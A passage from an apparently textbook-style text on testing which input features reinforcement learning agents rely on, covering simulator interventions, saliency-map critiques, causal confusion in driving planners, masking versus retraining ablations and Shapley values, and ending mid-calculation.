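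The scores also don't show whether the task requires a feature. An agent trained without the gap as an input might brake just as safely by using a proxy, such as the size of the car ahead in a camera image. Liessner and colleagues' speed controller might need the second upcoming speed limit on a road where limits change every 50 metres, even though that feature scored almost nothing on the test route.

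## Experiments that change the environment

An engineer can use a simulator to move the fast lane to the right and see whether the agent still drives well, without testing it in a country with that layout. This is an intervention, like lowering the grip for the Gran Turismo agent.

### Comparing two copies of one moment

Suppose the highway agent is following a slower car at a distance of 12 metres. The experimenter saves the complete state of the simulator, loads it twice, and moves the car ahead to 24 metres in one of the copies. The agent then chooses an action in each. If it slows down with a probability of 0.9 at 12 metres and 0.3 at 24 metres, the extra distance has lowered that probability by 0.6. For the original state s and the altered state s′, the two effects of interest are:

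effect on the action = π(a | s′) − π(a | s)

effect on the return = v(s′) − v(s)

The experimenter measures the effect on the return by letting both copies keep running and comparing the rewards the agent collects in each. Other drivers may behave partly at random, so she repeats the comparison many times and averages the results. The return can change even when the action doesn't, for instance because a longer gap is safer whatever the agent does.

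An intervention can also separate features that normally occur together. Most cars stop at a red light, so an agent that copies the car ahead usually behaves like one that obeys the light. Researchers can tell which the agent is doing by testing it in a scene where the car ahead runs the red light.

### Testing claims based on saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used interventions to test the kind of conclusion that researchers draw from saliency maps. They first reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 treated the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

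One of the three tested claims concerned Ms Pac-Man. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the agent. It did not eat the pellet and carried on as before. Eight of the untested claims come from Greydanus and colleagues. Their experiment with leaked moves supports their method in general, but not each of their interpretations of a map.

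Some claims can't be tested as worded. One example is the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, since it's unclear what observation could disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are highlighted, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results.

They then tested three such claims using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. They trained actor-critic agents on two games and drew a gradient map, a blurring map and an object map for each altered state.

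In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel is then highlighted on the saliency map. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular explanation that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If it has, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. When they shifted the whole wall sideways, the tunnel became less prominent on the map if it moved left and more prominent if it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle left with the bricks, but the original pattern still didn't reappear.

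The highlighting therefore depended on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one, which undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. It doesn't rule out that the agent aims at them, because the researchers measured the highlighting and not where the agent sent the ball.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as prominent on the maps as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

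- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because the agent died early. The prominence of the score on the maps hardly changed. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in prominence was between 0.04 and 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but in their detailed results three of the four are significant. All four are weak, since even the largest accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation.

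The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, since altering the score display hurt its performance. But some changes to the display hurt performance more than others, which could not be seen from the maps alone.

The last test concerned the enemies in Amidar, which seemed to stand out more when they were near the player. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the blurring maps gave closer enemies somewhat higher scores, with correlations between distance and score of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations had no consistent direction, ranging from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that varied during the game probably produced the original pattern. The object maps showed no consistent pattern even in ordinary play, so for those maps a simple plot would have been enough to cast doubt on the claim.

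Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but do not explain it. A map can suggest that the score or the tunnel is worth investigating, but only an experiment can show what role it plays in the agent's decisions.

### A benchmark that doesn't depend on human interpretation

When a claim based on a saliency map fails, the map may be wrong or the person may have misread it. The 2022 version of *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* raises this objection to Atrey and colleagues' approach, and tests the maps without human interpretation. It covers five methods and four deep Q-network agents, which play Ms Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 screens from each game. The methods are occlusion, blurring, RISE, LIME and SARFA. SARFA counts only changes that are specific to the chosen action.

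One test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the agent has learned should change drastically. Most maps did, but the blurring maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the action. This happened because the formula adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions. Counting only the output for the chosen action largely fixed the problem. LIME's maps also stayed similar by one of three measures, probably because LIME divides a given screen into the same regions whatever the network's weights are.

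The other test starts with a completely hidden screen and uncovers it 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the image, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. The researchers hid the screen in two ways, with black and with random noise. They also measured two outputs, the value of the chosen action and its advantage:

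advantage(s, a) = q(s, a) − average of q(s, a′) over all actions a′

The value mostly reflects how good the situation is, while the advantage reflects how much better an action is than the others. The table gives the average areas for Ms Pac-Man, where higher is better.

| Method | Value, black | Value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
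| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Blurring | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurring | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Changing the patches from black to grey makes one of the best methods do worse than a random map, or the reverse, depending on how the test hides the screen. The results also varied greatly from screen to screen. The 3.08 for black patches, for instance, has a standard deviation of 3.2.

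SARFA did best for the advantage in Ms Pac-Man, and occlusion for the value. None of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at for this game highlighted the displayed score, whereas the other methods often did. The score helps predict the return but isn't needed to choose a direction. The researchers advise choosing a method to fit a precise question, such as which objects' presence affected the choice of action.

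These results give another reason to treat maps as exploratory, besides the one Atrey and colleagues gave. Even before anyone interprets a map, its content depends on details that its maker may have chosen because the result looked reasonable. But the uncovering test also has a weakness, because it gives the network half-hidden screens that never occur in the game, whereas moving a brick wall in Toybox produces a screen the game could draw.

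### Causal confusion

An agent can earn a high return in training by relying on a feature that is only correlated with what matters. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) call this causal confusion in *ReCCoVER*. Their example is a medical program that decides who needs urgent care. Arm pain often accompanies a heart attack, so the program may learn to treat arm pain itself as urgent and send a patient with a minor arm injury to emergency care.

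The best-known example in reinforcement learning is an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns a reward by reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the training levels, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" led to the same behaviour and the same return. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported that the agent still ran to the end when they moved the coin elsewhere. Scoring the features in recorded play from the training levels could not have distinguished the two rules.

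In CoinRun, the researchers knew which correlation to break. ReCCoVER is a five-step procedure for finding such correlations in a trained policy before deployment.

1. It selects critical states, where the agent's value estimate is at least as high as in every state it could reach with its next action: v(s) ≥ v(s′).
2. It trains an additional network on the same task. In each episode, the network receives a random selection of the features along with a code for which ones they are, so it learns a separate policy for every selection.
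3. For each critical state, it creates altered versions by setting one feature to a different value and leaving the others alone. It keeps only versions that are new or rare in the agent's recorded experience.
4. It runs the original policy and each of the additional ones from every altered state for a few steps. If the original does badly and a policy without some feature does much better, it reports causal confusion.
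5. A person examines the reported cases and decides which features the agent should use in that part of the task.

Forcing a feature to a value breaks its connection with whatever normally determines it. The fourth step compares policies because a change can also make the task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach, in which case all the policies fail and the procedure reports nothing. Rarity in the third step is 1/√n for a state the agent has visited n times, or 1 for a state it has never visited. Gajcin and Dusparic require a rarity above 0.9, which excludes every state visited more than once.

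ReCCoVER was tested on a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid. The researchers added a feature describing the passenger, which normally correlates with the destination. To produce a confused agent, they scrambled the destination during training, so the taxi had to rely on the passenger's description. ReCCoVER selected 16 critical states and tried an average of 8.81 altered versions of each. It flagged confusion in four states where the taxi was about to drop off its passenger, one for each possible destination, but none at the pick-up points, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

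In the other task, a car waits behind another vehicle at a traffic light and can either move forward or stay. The agent loses 10 points for crashing or running a red light, and gains 10 each for crossing correctly and reaching the goal. Gajcin and Dusparic scrambled the colour of the light during training, so the agent learned to copy the vehicle ahead. ReCCoVER found two critical states and reported confusion in one of them. In the altered version, the vehicle ahead ran a red light and the agent followed it, while a policy without access to the other vehicle's action stopped. However, the agent can't ignore that action everywhere, because it needs that information to avoid a collision when the light is green.

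Gajcin and Dusparic then trained corrected agents that used the recommended features in the affected states, and ReCCoVER detected no confusion in either agent. For the taxi agent, this is reasonable evidence that the recommendation worked. But for the traffic light agent, they also changed the training environment so that the vehicle ahead sometimes ran red lights, and the agent may have improved because it experienced this situation, not because its features changed.

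In both tests, the researchers created the confusion on purpose and limited the search to four sets of features for the taxi and three for the traffic light. It is still unknown how often ReCCoVER would find a correlation that nobody suspected. The choice of critical states is also a concern for driving. A state after a successful emergency stop can have a higher value than the one just before it, so the moment when the car has to brake may not count as critical.

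### Removing and moving objects around a driving planner

Larger driving experiments of this kind exist, but their planners learned by imitation, in which a network learns to reproduce an expert driver's recorded decisions and receives no reward. These studies therefore show how to carry out such tests but provide only indirect evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) trained PlanT, a planner that imitates a rule-based driving program in the CARLA simulator. PlanT receives a list of vehicles with their positions, directions, sizes and speeds, much like the table in highway-env, along with the next segments of the route. It outputs the points the car should pass through over the next few moments. For comparison, they also trained PlanCNN, an imitation planner that receives the same information as a top-down image.

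*PlanT: Explainable Planning Transformers via Object-Level Representations* tests whether each planner can identify the vehicle that matters most. For PlanCNN, it erases one vehicle at a time and measures how far the planned points move. For PlanT, it adds up the attention weights without erasing any vehicles. The rule-based expert then drives while detecting only the top-ranked vehicle. Because the expert brakes for one vehicle at a time, a perfect ranking would let it drive as well as usual.

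The measure of success was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Material for PlanT*). A car that finishes its route but commits each of these offences once scores 1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The table shows the restricted expert's score as a percentage of its normal score.

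| How the top vehicle was chosen | Expert's relative score |
|---|---|
| Nearest vehicle | 29.13 |
| PlanCNN, erasing one vehicle at a time | 82.83 |
| PlanT, attention weights | 96.82 |

Distance alone is a poor guide to which cars matter. A slower car can matter more than two nearer ones that are pulling away quickly, and PlanT's attention picked out the slower car in such a case. In one failure, the highest attention went to an irrelevant car close behind.

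The comparison doesn't show that attention is a better explanation than erasing vehicles, because the planners differ as well as the methods. Also, the expert does the driving in the test, so the score measures which vehicle the expert needs rather than which one the planner uses. A planner could give the right vehicle the most attention, base its path on something else, and still get the same score.

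In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a successor to the planner PlanT, again to imitate a rule-based expert. They then altered individual scenes to see how the new planner reacted. In one scene, roadworks blocked the car's lane and the planner correctly steered around them. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner steered as though they were still in its own. When they left the warning sign in place but removed the cones behind it, the planner drove straight at the sign. It had apparently learned a fixed response to cones, because all the roadworks in its training scenes looked alike.

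They found a more dangerous proxy by rotating the car. The car was waiting behind an obstacle while oncoming traffic blocked the other lane, so the correct action was to keep waiting. In all four scenes they tested, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees. In the training data, the expert had only turned out when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to use the car's angle as a substitute for checking the traffic.

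The planner also seems to use the speed limit as a proxy for the car's speed, which it doesn't observe. When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 kilometres per hour as a pedestrian crossed ahead, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian, as if the car were going faster and needed longer to stop. Adding speed to the observation made the planner worse overall in preliminary trials, which Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute to causal confusion.

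Driving scores alone would not have revealed these causes. PlanT 2.0 outscored its own expert on one set of routes, 74.7 to 73, but scored less than half as much as the expert on a harder set. However, most of the interventions cover a single scene, so they show that a flaw exists but not how often it causes a crash.

Both studies compare their driving scores with those of planners that learned by reinforcement (Roach in the earlier study, Think2Drive and CaRL in the later one), but they altered scenes only for the imitation planners. An agent that learns by trial and error might well avoid the rotation error, because during training it would sometimes turn out too early and crash. Trial and error would not correct the cone error if all the roadworks the agent encountered had the same cones. The CoinRun agent, which learned by reinforcement, was misled by a correlation that held in all its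 training levels.

### Where these experiments can mislead

The most informative scenes are often the least familiar to the agent. A car could stand at 30 degrees to its lane with traffic coming towards it, but the PlanT 2.0 planner never trained on such a scene, so its mistake could reflect a general failure in unfamiliar scenes rather than reliance on the angle. Changing the angle gradually helps to distinguish these explanations. Gerstenecker and colleagues measured the planned speed at many angles and found that it jumped abruptly to normal driving speed at a similar angle in all four scenes, which fits a learned cue better than random error. They found another threshold with a parked car that pulls out. The planner slowed down more as the distance shrank, but at less than 6 metres it planned to drive straight into the car at 36 kilometres per hour.

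Many features of an environment can't be changed without affecting others. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant features. Moving the player in Amidar, for example, changes its distance to every enemy. On a highway, moving the car ahead closer to the agent shortens the gap between them but lengthens the gap in front of that car. If the observation lists cars by distance, the move can also put the car in a different row, and the network may react to the new order instead of the new distance. The effect of traffic density is even harder to isolate, because denser traffic means shorter gaps and usually lower speeds. An experimenter can report the combined effect, but separating the effect of the gaps requires holding speeds constant, which creates traffic that rarely exists.

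The simulator can interfere with these experiments by reacting to the agent. In CARLA, the parked car pulls out at a time that depends on the approaching car's speed. The planner recognised the arrangement of parked cars and braked early, which delayed the parked car and led to a situation that never occurred in training. A change that slows the planner's approach would therefore also change what the parked car does. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory, because an agent's memory of one change can affect its response to the next.

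It is also uncertain how far the results apply to real roads. In the main experiments with both versions of PlanT, the planner received exact positions from the simulator. When Renz and colleagues used simulated cameras and a laser scanner instead, the driving score fell from 81.36 to 57.66, partly because these sensors covered less of the surroundings. If a car with these sensors fails to brake, the system may not have detected the obstacle, so researchers who move the obstacle to test the planner can no longer attribute the failure to the planner alone.

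Gerstenecker and colleagues expect most of their findings to hold for camera-based planners in CARLA, because the faults come from the training data. They acknowledge that some findings may be specific to the simulator or to the expert. Real roadworks vary far more than CARLA's, so a planner trained on real roads might never learn to depend on cones. It could still learn other proxies that CARLA doesn't contain, which experiments in CARLA wouldn't reveal.

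## Experiments that remove a feature from the agent's input

An engineer can also leave the traffic unchanged, remove a feature from the agent's observation, and see how well the car drives without it. Masking removes the feature from the trained policy's input, while retraining ablation trains a new policy without the feature. The two methods can give opposite answers, even for the simple car on the two-junction route.

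That car follows the arrow on each sign and ignores the distance. If the engineer masks the arrow at the second junction by showing one that points left or right at random, the car is in effect guessing, and its expected return falls from 9 to 4. A new agent that trains without the arrow learns to turn left at "2 miles" and still earns 9. If J is the expected return, π the original policy and π₋ᵢ a policy trained without feature i, the losses are:

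loss from masking = J(π) − J(π with feature i hidden) = 9 − 4 = 5

loss from retraining = J(π) − J(π₋ᵢ) = 9 − 9 = 0

Masking the arrow measures how much this policy relies on it, while retraining without it measures how easily a learner can replace the arrow. An engineer needs the masking result if she worries that mud will cover the arrow, and the retraining result if she is deciding whether the next car needs an arrow detector.

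*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an ablation as a controlled experiment that isolates one component and holds the rest fixed. Masking a feature fits this description well, because every weight in the network stays the same. Retraining the agent without the feature changes all the weights, and two agents trained in the same way can differ by chance, so a single retrained agent is weak evidence of the feature's effect.

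### What to put in place of the hidden feature

Masking always means substituting another value for the hidden one. Suppose a car brakes whenever the gap ahead, in metres, is smaller than its speed in metres per second. The engineer has recorded four moments:

| Moment | Speed | Gap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | Brake |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | Carry on |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | Brake |
| 4 | 30 | 45 | Carry on |

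She now masks the gap in moment 1, where the car brakes with a probability of 1. The measured effect depends entirely on the replacement:

| Replacement | Gaps the policy receives | Probability of braking | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed at the average | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Shuffled values | 8, 14, 25 or 45 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Conditional samples | 8 or 14 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

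Replacing a feature with a fixed value is easy, but the result can depend on which value is used. In this example, the gap looks irrelevant when it is replaced with zero and decisive when it is replaced with its average. A fixed value is the right choice when it imitates a real fault, such as a sensor that reads zero when it fails.

Shuffling replaces a feature's value with one from another recorded moment. The statistician Leo Breiman popularised it in 2001 to measure which variables matter in random forests, which combine many decision trees. Shuffling corresponds to marginal removal, so it can give a car travelling at 30 metres per second a gap of 8 metres. Conditional sampling corresponds to conditional removal and draws only from the 10 recorded moments with the same speed.

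Conditional samples avoid such combinations, but the other features can then reveal the masked value. At the second junction, "2 miles" always appears with a left arrow, so the masked car always receives the correct arrow and performs as well as before, even though its policy depends only on the arrow. Shuffling the arrows would lower its performance.

Veronese and colleagues used random replacement to test the rules they had extracted from trained agents. They changed the values of one kind of statement at a time and measured how often the rules still matched the agent's action. For the warehouse robots, agreement fell most when they changed what the robot was carrying or where the shelves for delivery were, and least when they changed the other robot's position. In a game where two agents guard a landmark against a third, changing any one kind of statement had only a slight effect. They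 take this as a sign that all the features are equally important, but it could also mean that the features overlap, so that the rules still work when one of them is wrong. Both tests measure the extracted rules, and the network itself might respond differently.

If the engineer masks the gap for a whole drive by drawing a new one at every step, the car ahead appears to jump back and forth, which neither real traffic nor a broken sensor is likely to produce. Substituting a continuous stretch of gaps from another drive keeps the movement smooth. An agent with memory may remember the real gap for a while after the masking starts, as the Pong agent seemed to remember the ball, so a short test can underestimate how much it relies on the gap.

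### Remove and retrain in image classification

Work on image classifiers made retraining a well-known test. Researchers checked a saliency map by covering the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how much the classifier's accuracy dropped. But as with the half-hidden Atari screens, the classifier might fail because the covered areas looked unfamiliar, not because it lacked the information underneath.

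Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim proposed a solution called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). ROAR ranks the pixels of every image with an attribution method, replaces a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new classifier on the altered images. If the ranking is good, accuracy should drop more than it does when ROAR replaces the same number of random pixels.

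Many popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random removal. Only certain ways of combining several noisy maps did better. The experiments also showed that the remaining pixels carried a lot of information. With 90 percent of the pixels replaced at random, a retrained network still classified well over half of the photographs in a large collection correctly, while the original network got almost none right.

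Rong and colleagues described a weakness of ROAR in 2022. The shape of the removed region can reveal the image's class, since a map that outlines a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. Removing the same feature from every observation of a driving agent avoids this leak. But unlike a classifier, a driving agent gathers its own training data, so if it drives badly without the feature, it may never reach the situations from which it could learn to drive well.

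### A planner with and without its own speed

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (*DriveMLP*, 2026) tested how much a driving planner benefits from observing its own car's state (velocity, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turning). The planner, DriveMLP, is a small neural network with about 2.3 million weights, trained by reinforcement learning. The reward is highest when the car matches a human driver's position and speed at the same moment of a recorded drive. A run ends with a penalty if the car crashes, leaves the road or strays too far from the human's speed.

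For comparison, they trained the same network and a transformer (a network built from attention layers) to imitate the human's recorded actions directly. They tested on Val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenes in which the planner drives in closed loop while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

| Network | Training | Score without own state | Score with own state | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
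| DriveMLP | Reinforcement | 78.79 | 90.38 | +11.59 |
| DriveMLP | Imitation | 54.90 | 53.64 | −1.26 |
| Transformer | Imitation | 61.25 | 54.76 | −6.49 |

The same four measurements improved the planner trained by reinforcement learning and made both imitation planners worse. Canevaro and colleagues also cite an earlier imitation planner, Diffusion Planner, whose score fell by about 10 points when its input included its own car's state.

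Their explanation is causal confusion. Human drivers change their speed and steering gradually, so what a car is doing now predicts very well what it does next. If the recorded acceleration stays the same from one moment to the next 95 percent of the time, a planner that just repeats the current acceleration is right equally often, but it never starts to brake. Imitation training hardly penalises this, because it compares the planner's actions with the driver's one at a time, and the planner's actions don't affect the situations that follow.

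A planner that drives during training crashes and loses reward if it keeps its current acceleration towards a stationary car. It can use its measured speed to decide how hard to brake. To stop within d metres from a speed of v, a car has to brake at v² / (2d). With 20 metres left, that is 2.5 metres per second squared at a speed of 10 metres per second, but 5.6 at a speed of 15. Without its speed as an input, a planner can't determine which is needed, unless it can infer this from another feature.

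Canevaro and colleagues offer this account as a hypothesis, and their ablation is consistent with it but doesn't test it. A direct test would show the trained imitation planner an obstacle and alter only the reported acceleration. If the planner brakes only when the reported acceleration indicates that the car is already braking, it has learned to copy. Another of their experiments gives some indirect support. When they added heavy random noise to the planners' actions, DriveMLP still scored above 82 with traffic that reacts to the car, while Diffusion Planner dropped to nearly 40. This suggests DriveMLP learned to correct its own errors, but the two planners differ in much more than their training.

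The table also doesn't show how much the scores vary by chance. Canevaro and colleagues averaged their highway-env results over three training runs, but they report neither the number of runs nor any margin of error for these nuPlan scores. They imply, but don't explicitly say, that each score comes from a separately trained network.

Other results in the paper give a rough idea of which differences could be due to chance. On a harder set of scenes, DriveMLP's scores have margins of 2.4 and 2.7 points. Changing a training setting, such as the discount factor or the number of examples per update, lowered its score by 1.4 to 4 points in reactive traffic. The gain of 11.59 is much larger than these figures, so it is probably real. The imitation-trained DriveMLP's loss of 1.26 could easily be due to chance. The transformer's loss of 6.49 is more convincing, but it may come from a single training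 run. The paper also has no results for a reinforcement-trained transformer without its own state as input, so the evidence of a benefit for reinforcement learning comes from only one network design.

### Racing without speed, colour or sight

An earlier ablation used a successor to the Gran Turismo agent. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that takes as input a 64-by-64-pixel camera image, instead of the curvature of the road ahead, and 17 numbers about the car's motion and controls. On the Monza track, it beat the fastest of more than 130,000 human players in 94 percent of its laps.

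The researchers then trained new agents without some of these inputs. Agents were slower without velocity, with a black-and-white image, or with an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Agents without any image could not drive at all. (The researchers also removed acceleration, but they plot the result without discussing it.) These differences make sense if agents can use the remaining inputs as proxies for the missing information. A black-and-white image still shows where the track goes, and successive changes in the controls give some information about speed, but without an image, nothing in the observation shows where the next bend is.

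Vasco and colleagues also altered what the trained agent saw. The agent drove considerably worse at a different time of day, which changed the lighting. A policy can therefore depend heavily on the look of its training images, even though a new agent can learn to drive without colour. However, a change of daylight affects brightness and shadows as well as colour. The study's saliency maps highlighted the rear-view mirror, but the agent still achieved superhuman lap times without it.

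Each condition in the main ablation had five training runs, and the fastest policy from each run drove 100 laps. The 500 laps per condition show how consistently those five policies drive, but they provide only five observations of the result of training without velocity. Picking the fastest policy from each run also hides how often training goes badly.

Some information helps an agent learn even though the policy never receives it. During training, the critic of this racing agent receives the positions of 177 points along the track ahead, while the policy relies on the camera. When Vasco and colleagues gave the critic camera images instead, the agents raced worse. The researchers excluded one of the five runs from the analysis because the agent learned nothing useful, so the published comparison understates how much performance dropped.

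*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) found a similar effect in races against opponents. When the critic lacked such global information, the agent failed to finish first in most races. This comparison used the best of three training runs for each condition, judged by winning margin, so it too provides little evidence about a typical run.

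### When a feature helps an agent learn but not act

A laboratory experiment by Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) shows the difference between learning and acting most clearly. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, they trained agents to rotate a cylinder in a tabletop water channel, either to reduce the drag on it or to increase it. The reward at each moment was the change in drag since the start of the run, with its sign reversed when the task was to reduce drag.

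All the agents observed the drag, their last command and the motor's speed. Some also received a detailed measurement of the flow behind the cylinder. Each condition had ten 60-minute training runs on the physical apparatus.

| Task | With flow measurements | Without flow measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce drag | 32.4% less | 31.4% less |
| Increase drag | 25.5% more | 1.8% more |

Without the flow measurements, agents still learned to reduce drag, though more slowly and less consistently. None of the ten agents learned to increase drag substantially.

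Terpin and D'Andrea recorded the commands of agents that had flow measurements and replayed them as fixed sequences, without any observations. The replays increased drag by 23.2 percent and reduced it by 32.1 percent, nearly as much as the live agents. A fixed sequence of commands can therefore increase drag without observing the flow, but the agents without flow measurements didn't find one that was effective.

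The likely obstacle was the reward in the first moments of a run. In 94.4 percent of the analysed runs, drag fell at first, even in most of those where it later rose. This initial drop rewards an agent that is learning to reduce drag and penalises one that is learning to increase it. It is still unclear how the flow measurements help an agent overcome this obstacle. A similar effect is conceivable in driving, because braking before a hairpin reduces progress before it brings any benefit.

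The replays started from matched conditions, with a minute for the water to settle before each one. Terpin and D'Andrea haven't tested whether the fixed sequences would still work under a disturbance, and the live agents were still slightly better at increasing drag. The finding that agents fail without flow measurements is also limited to this reward and an hour of training, and some agents might have succeeded with more time.

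### The objection to retraining

Beechey and colleagues reject explaining an existing agent by training a new one without a feature, because the new agent solves a different problem and may not resemble the original. A resemblance is least likely if the original was far from optimal or didn't learn from rewards at all. They also warn that the new agent may never settle on a stable policy, because it no longer observes the full state.

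Suppose a car brakes too late because something went wrong in its training. An engineer trains a new agent without the gap to the car ahead in its input, and it learns to brake in time by using the other car's speed and size. This shows that an agent can brake safely without that input, but it doesn't explain why the first car brakes late. The objection to retraining is sound for that question, and the engineer should use masking or an intervention instead.

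But it is still useful to know whether braking requires the gap. A manufacturer deciding whether to fit a radar needs to know how well a car can learn to drive without one. Switching off the present car's radar is a poor guide, since the manufacturer would never sell a car that had learned to drive with radar but had it switched off. Beechey and colleagues themselves say that retraining may be a promising direction for future work.

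When a new agent trained without a feature fails, the task may be impossible without that feature, or the training method may just have missed a good policy, as it did in the water channel. To investigate, the engineer can train a "student", which also lacks the feature, to copy the original agent's actions, including in situations that the student reaches by its own mistakes, as VIPER does with its decision trees. If the student drives well, the feature isn't needed for driving, and the new agent failed because its training missed a good policy. If the student also fails, the engineer still can't tell which explanation is right, because copying can fail even when the task is possible without the feature.

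### Designing a sound ablation

A convincing retraining ablation needs several training runs for each condition, with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the network's initial weights and other chance events. The spread between runs then shows how large a difference could arise by chance. For n₁ runs with the feature and n₂ without it, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is

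difference ± t × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores across runs and t is a factor that shrinks as the number of runs grows. Suppose DriveMLP's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points. With five runs per condition, t is about 2.3 and the margin is 4.4 points. The gain of 11.59 would then have an interval from 7.2 to 16.0, while the loss of 1.26 would have one from a loss of 5.6 to a gain of 3.1. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 70 runs per condition.

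Testing each policy on more scenes doesn't solve this problem, because it only measures the same few policies more precisely. More scenes do help in a masking experiment, which tests a single policy. Every condition should also use the same test scenes, with identical starting positions and random traffic events. The engineer can then subtract the scores scene by scene, so that a difficult junction doesn't count against only one condition. All conditions should get the same amount of training, and failed runs should stay in the results. If the training settings were chosen for the full observation, the engineer should also search for settings that suit the agent without the feature.

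Safety and comfort need separate measures, because planners with similar overall scores can differ in both. DriveMLP and Diffusion Planner have almost the same overall score on Val14 with recorded traffic, 90.39 and 89.86. DriveMLP had no at-fault collisions in 97.27 percent of scenes, compared with 96.20 percent for Diffusion Planner, but it drove comfortably in only 87.39 percent, compared with 92.49 percent. Canevaro and colleagues report these separate measures only for the complete planner, so their ablation doesn't show whether removing the planner's own state from its input makes it crash more or just drive less smoothly.

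Removing one feature at a time can also miss the importance of features that can replace each other, such as the arrow and the distance. An agent trained without one of them performs just as well, but an agent trained without both performs worse. The DriveMLP ablation removes velocity, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turning together, so it can't separate their effects. For example, velocity might account for all the benefit to the planner trained by reinforcement learning, and acceleration for all the harm to the others.

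As with exact Shapley values, testing every combination of n features takes 2ⁿ conditions. DriveMLP's four measurements give 16 conditions, which makes 80 training runs at five runs per condition. Each run takes about 112 hours of GPU time, so the total is roughly 9,000 hours. Retraining for every combination of the 25 numbers in the highway-env table is infeasible. Grouping the numbers by column, so that an agent loses the speeds of all cars at once, reduces them to five groups and 32 combinations.

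An engineer can also train one network with random features hidden, as ReCCoVER does, and use it for every combination, though it may perform worse on each combination than an agent trained only for that one. Masking needs no training, so an engineer can test all 25 numbers singly and in pairs, a total of 325 conditions, and then retrain only for those that matter most. This can miss a feature like the flow measurements, which an agent may need to learn a policy but not to carry it out.

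## Where ablation and attribution agree, and where they differ

Running an attribution method, a masking test and a retraining test on one agent can produce three different rankings of its features, even if every measurement is correct. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

### Two features that can partly replace each other

A driving agent observes the distance to the car ahead (D), whether that car's brake light is on (B) and the number of its own lane (L). The engineer trains new agents with every combination of these features, often enough that chance hardly affects the averages. The lane number makes no difference to any of them, so four returns describe all the results:

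| Features available during training | Average return |
|---|---|
| Neither D nor B | 40 |
| B without D | 80 |
| D without B | 90 |
| D and B | 100 |

Agents without D lose 100 − 80 = 20, agents without B lose 100 − 90 = 10, and agents without L lose nothing. Agents with neither D nor B lose 60, twice the sum of the separate losses. An agent without the brake light can still brake when the distance gets short, and one without the distance can brake when the light comes on, but an agent with neither can't tell when to brake.

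Shapley values divide the full 60 points by averaging what each feature adds over the possible orders:

φ(D) = ½ [(90 − 40) + (100 − 80)] = 35

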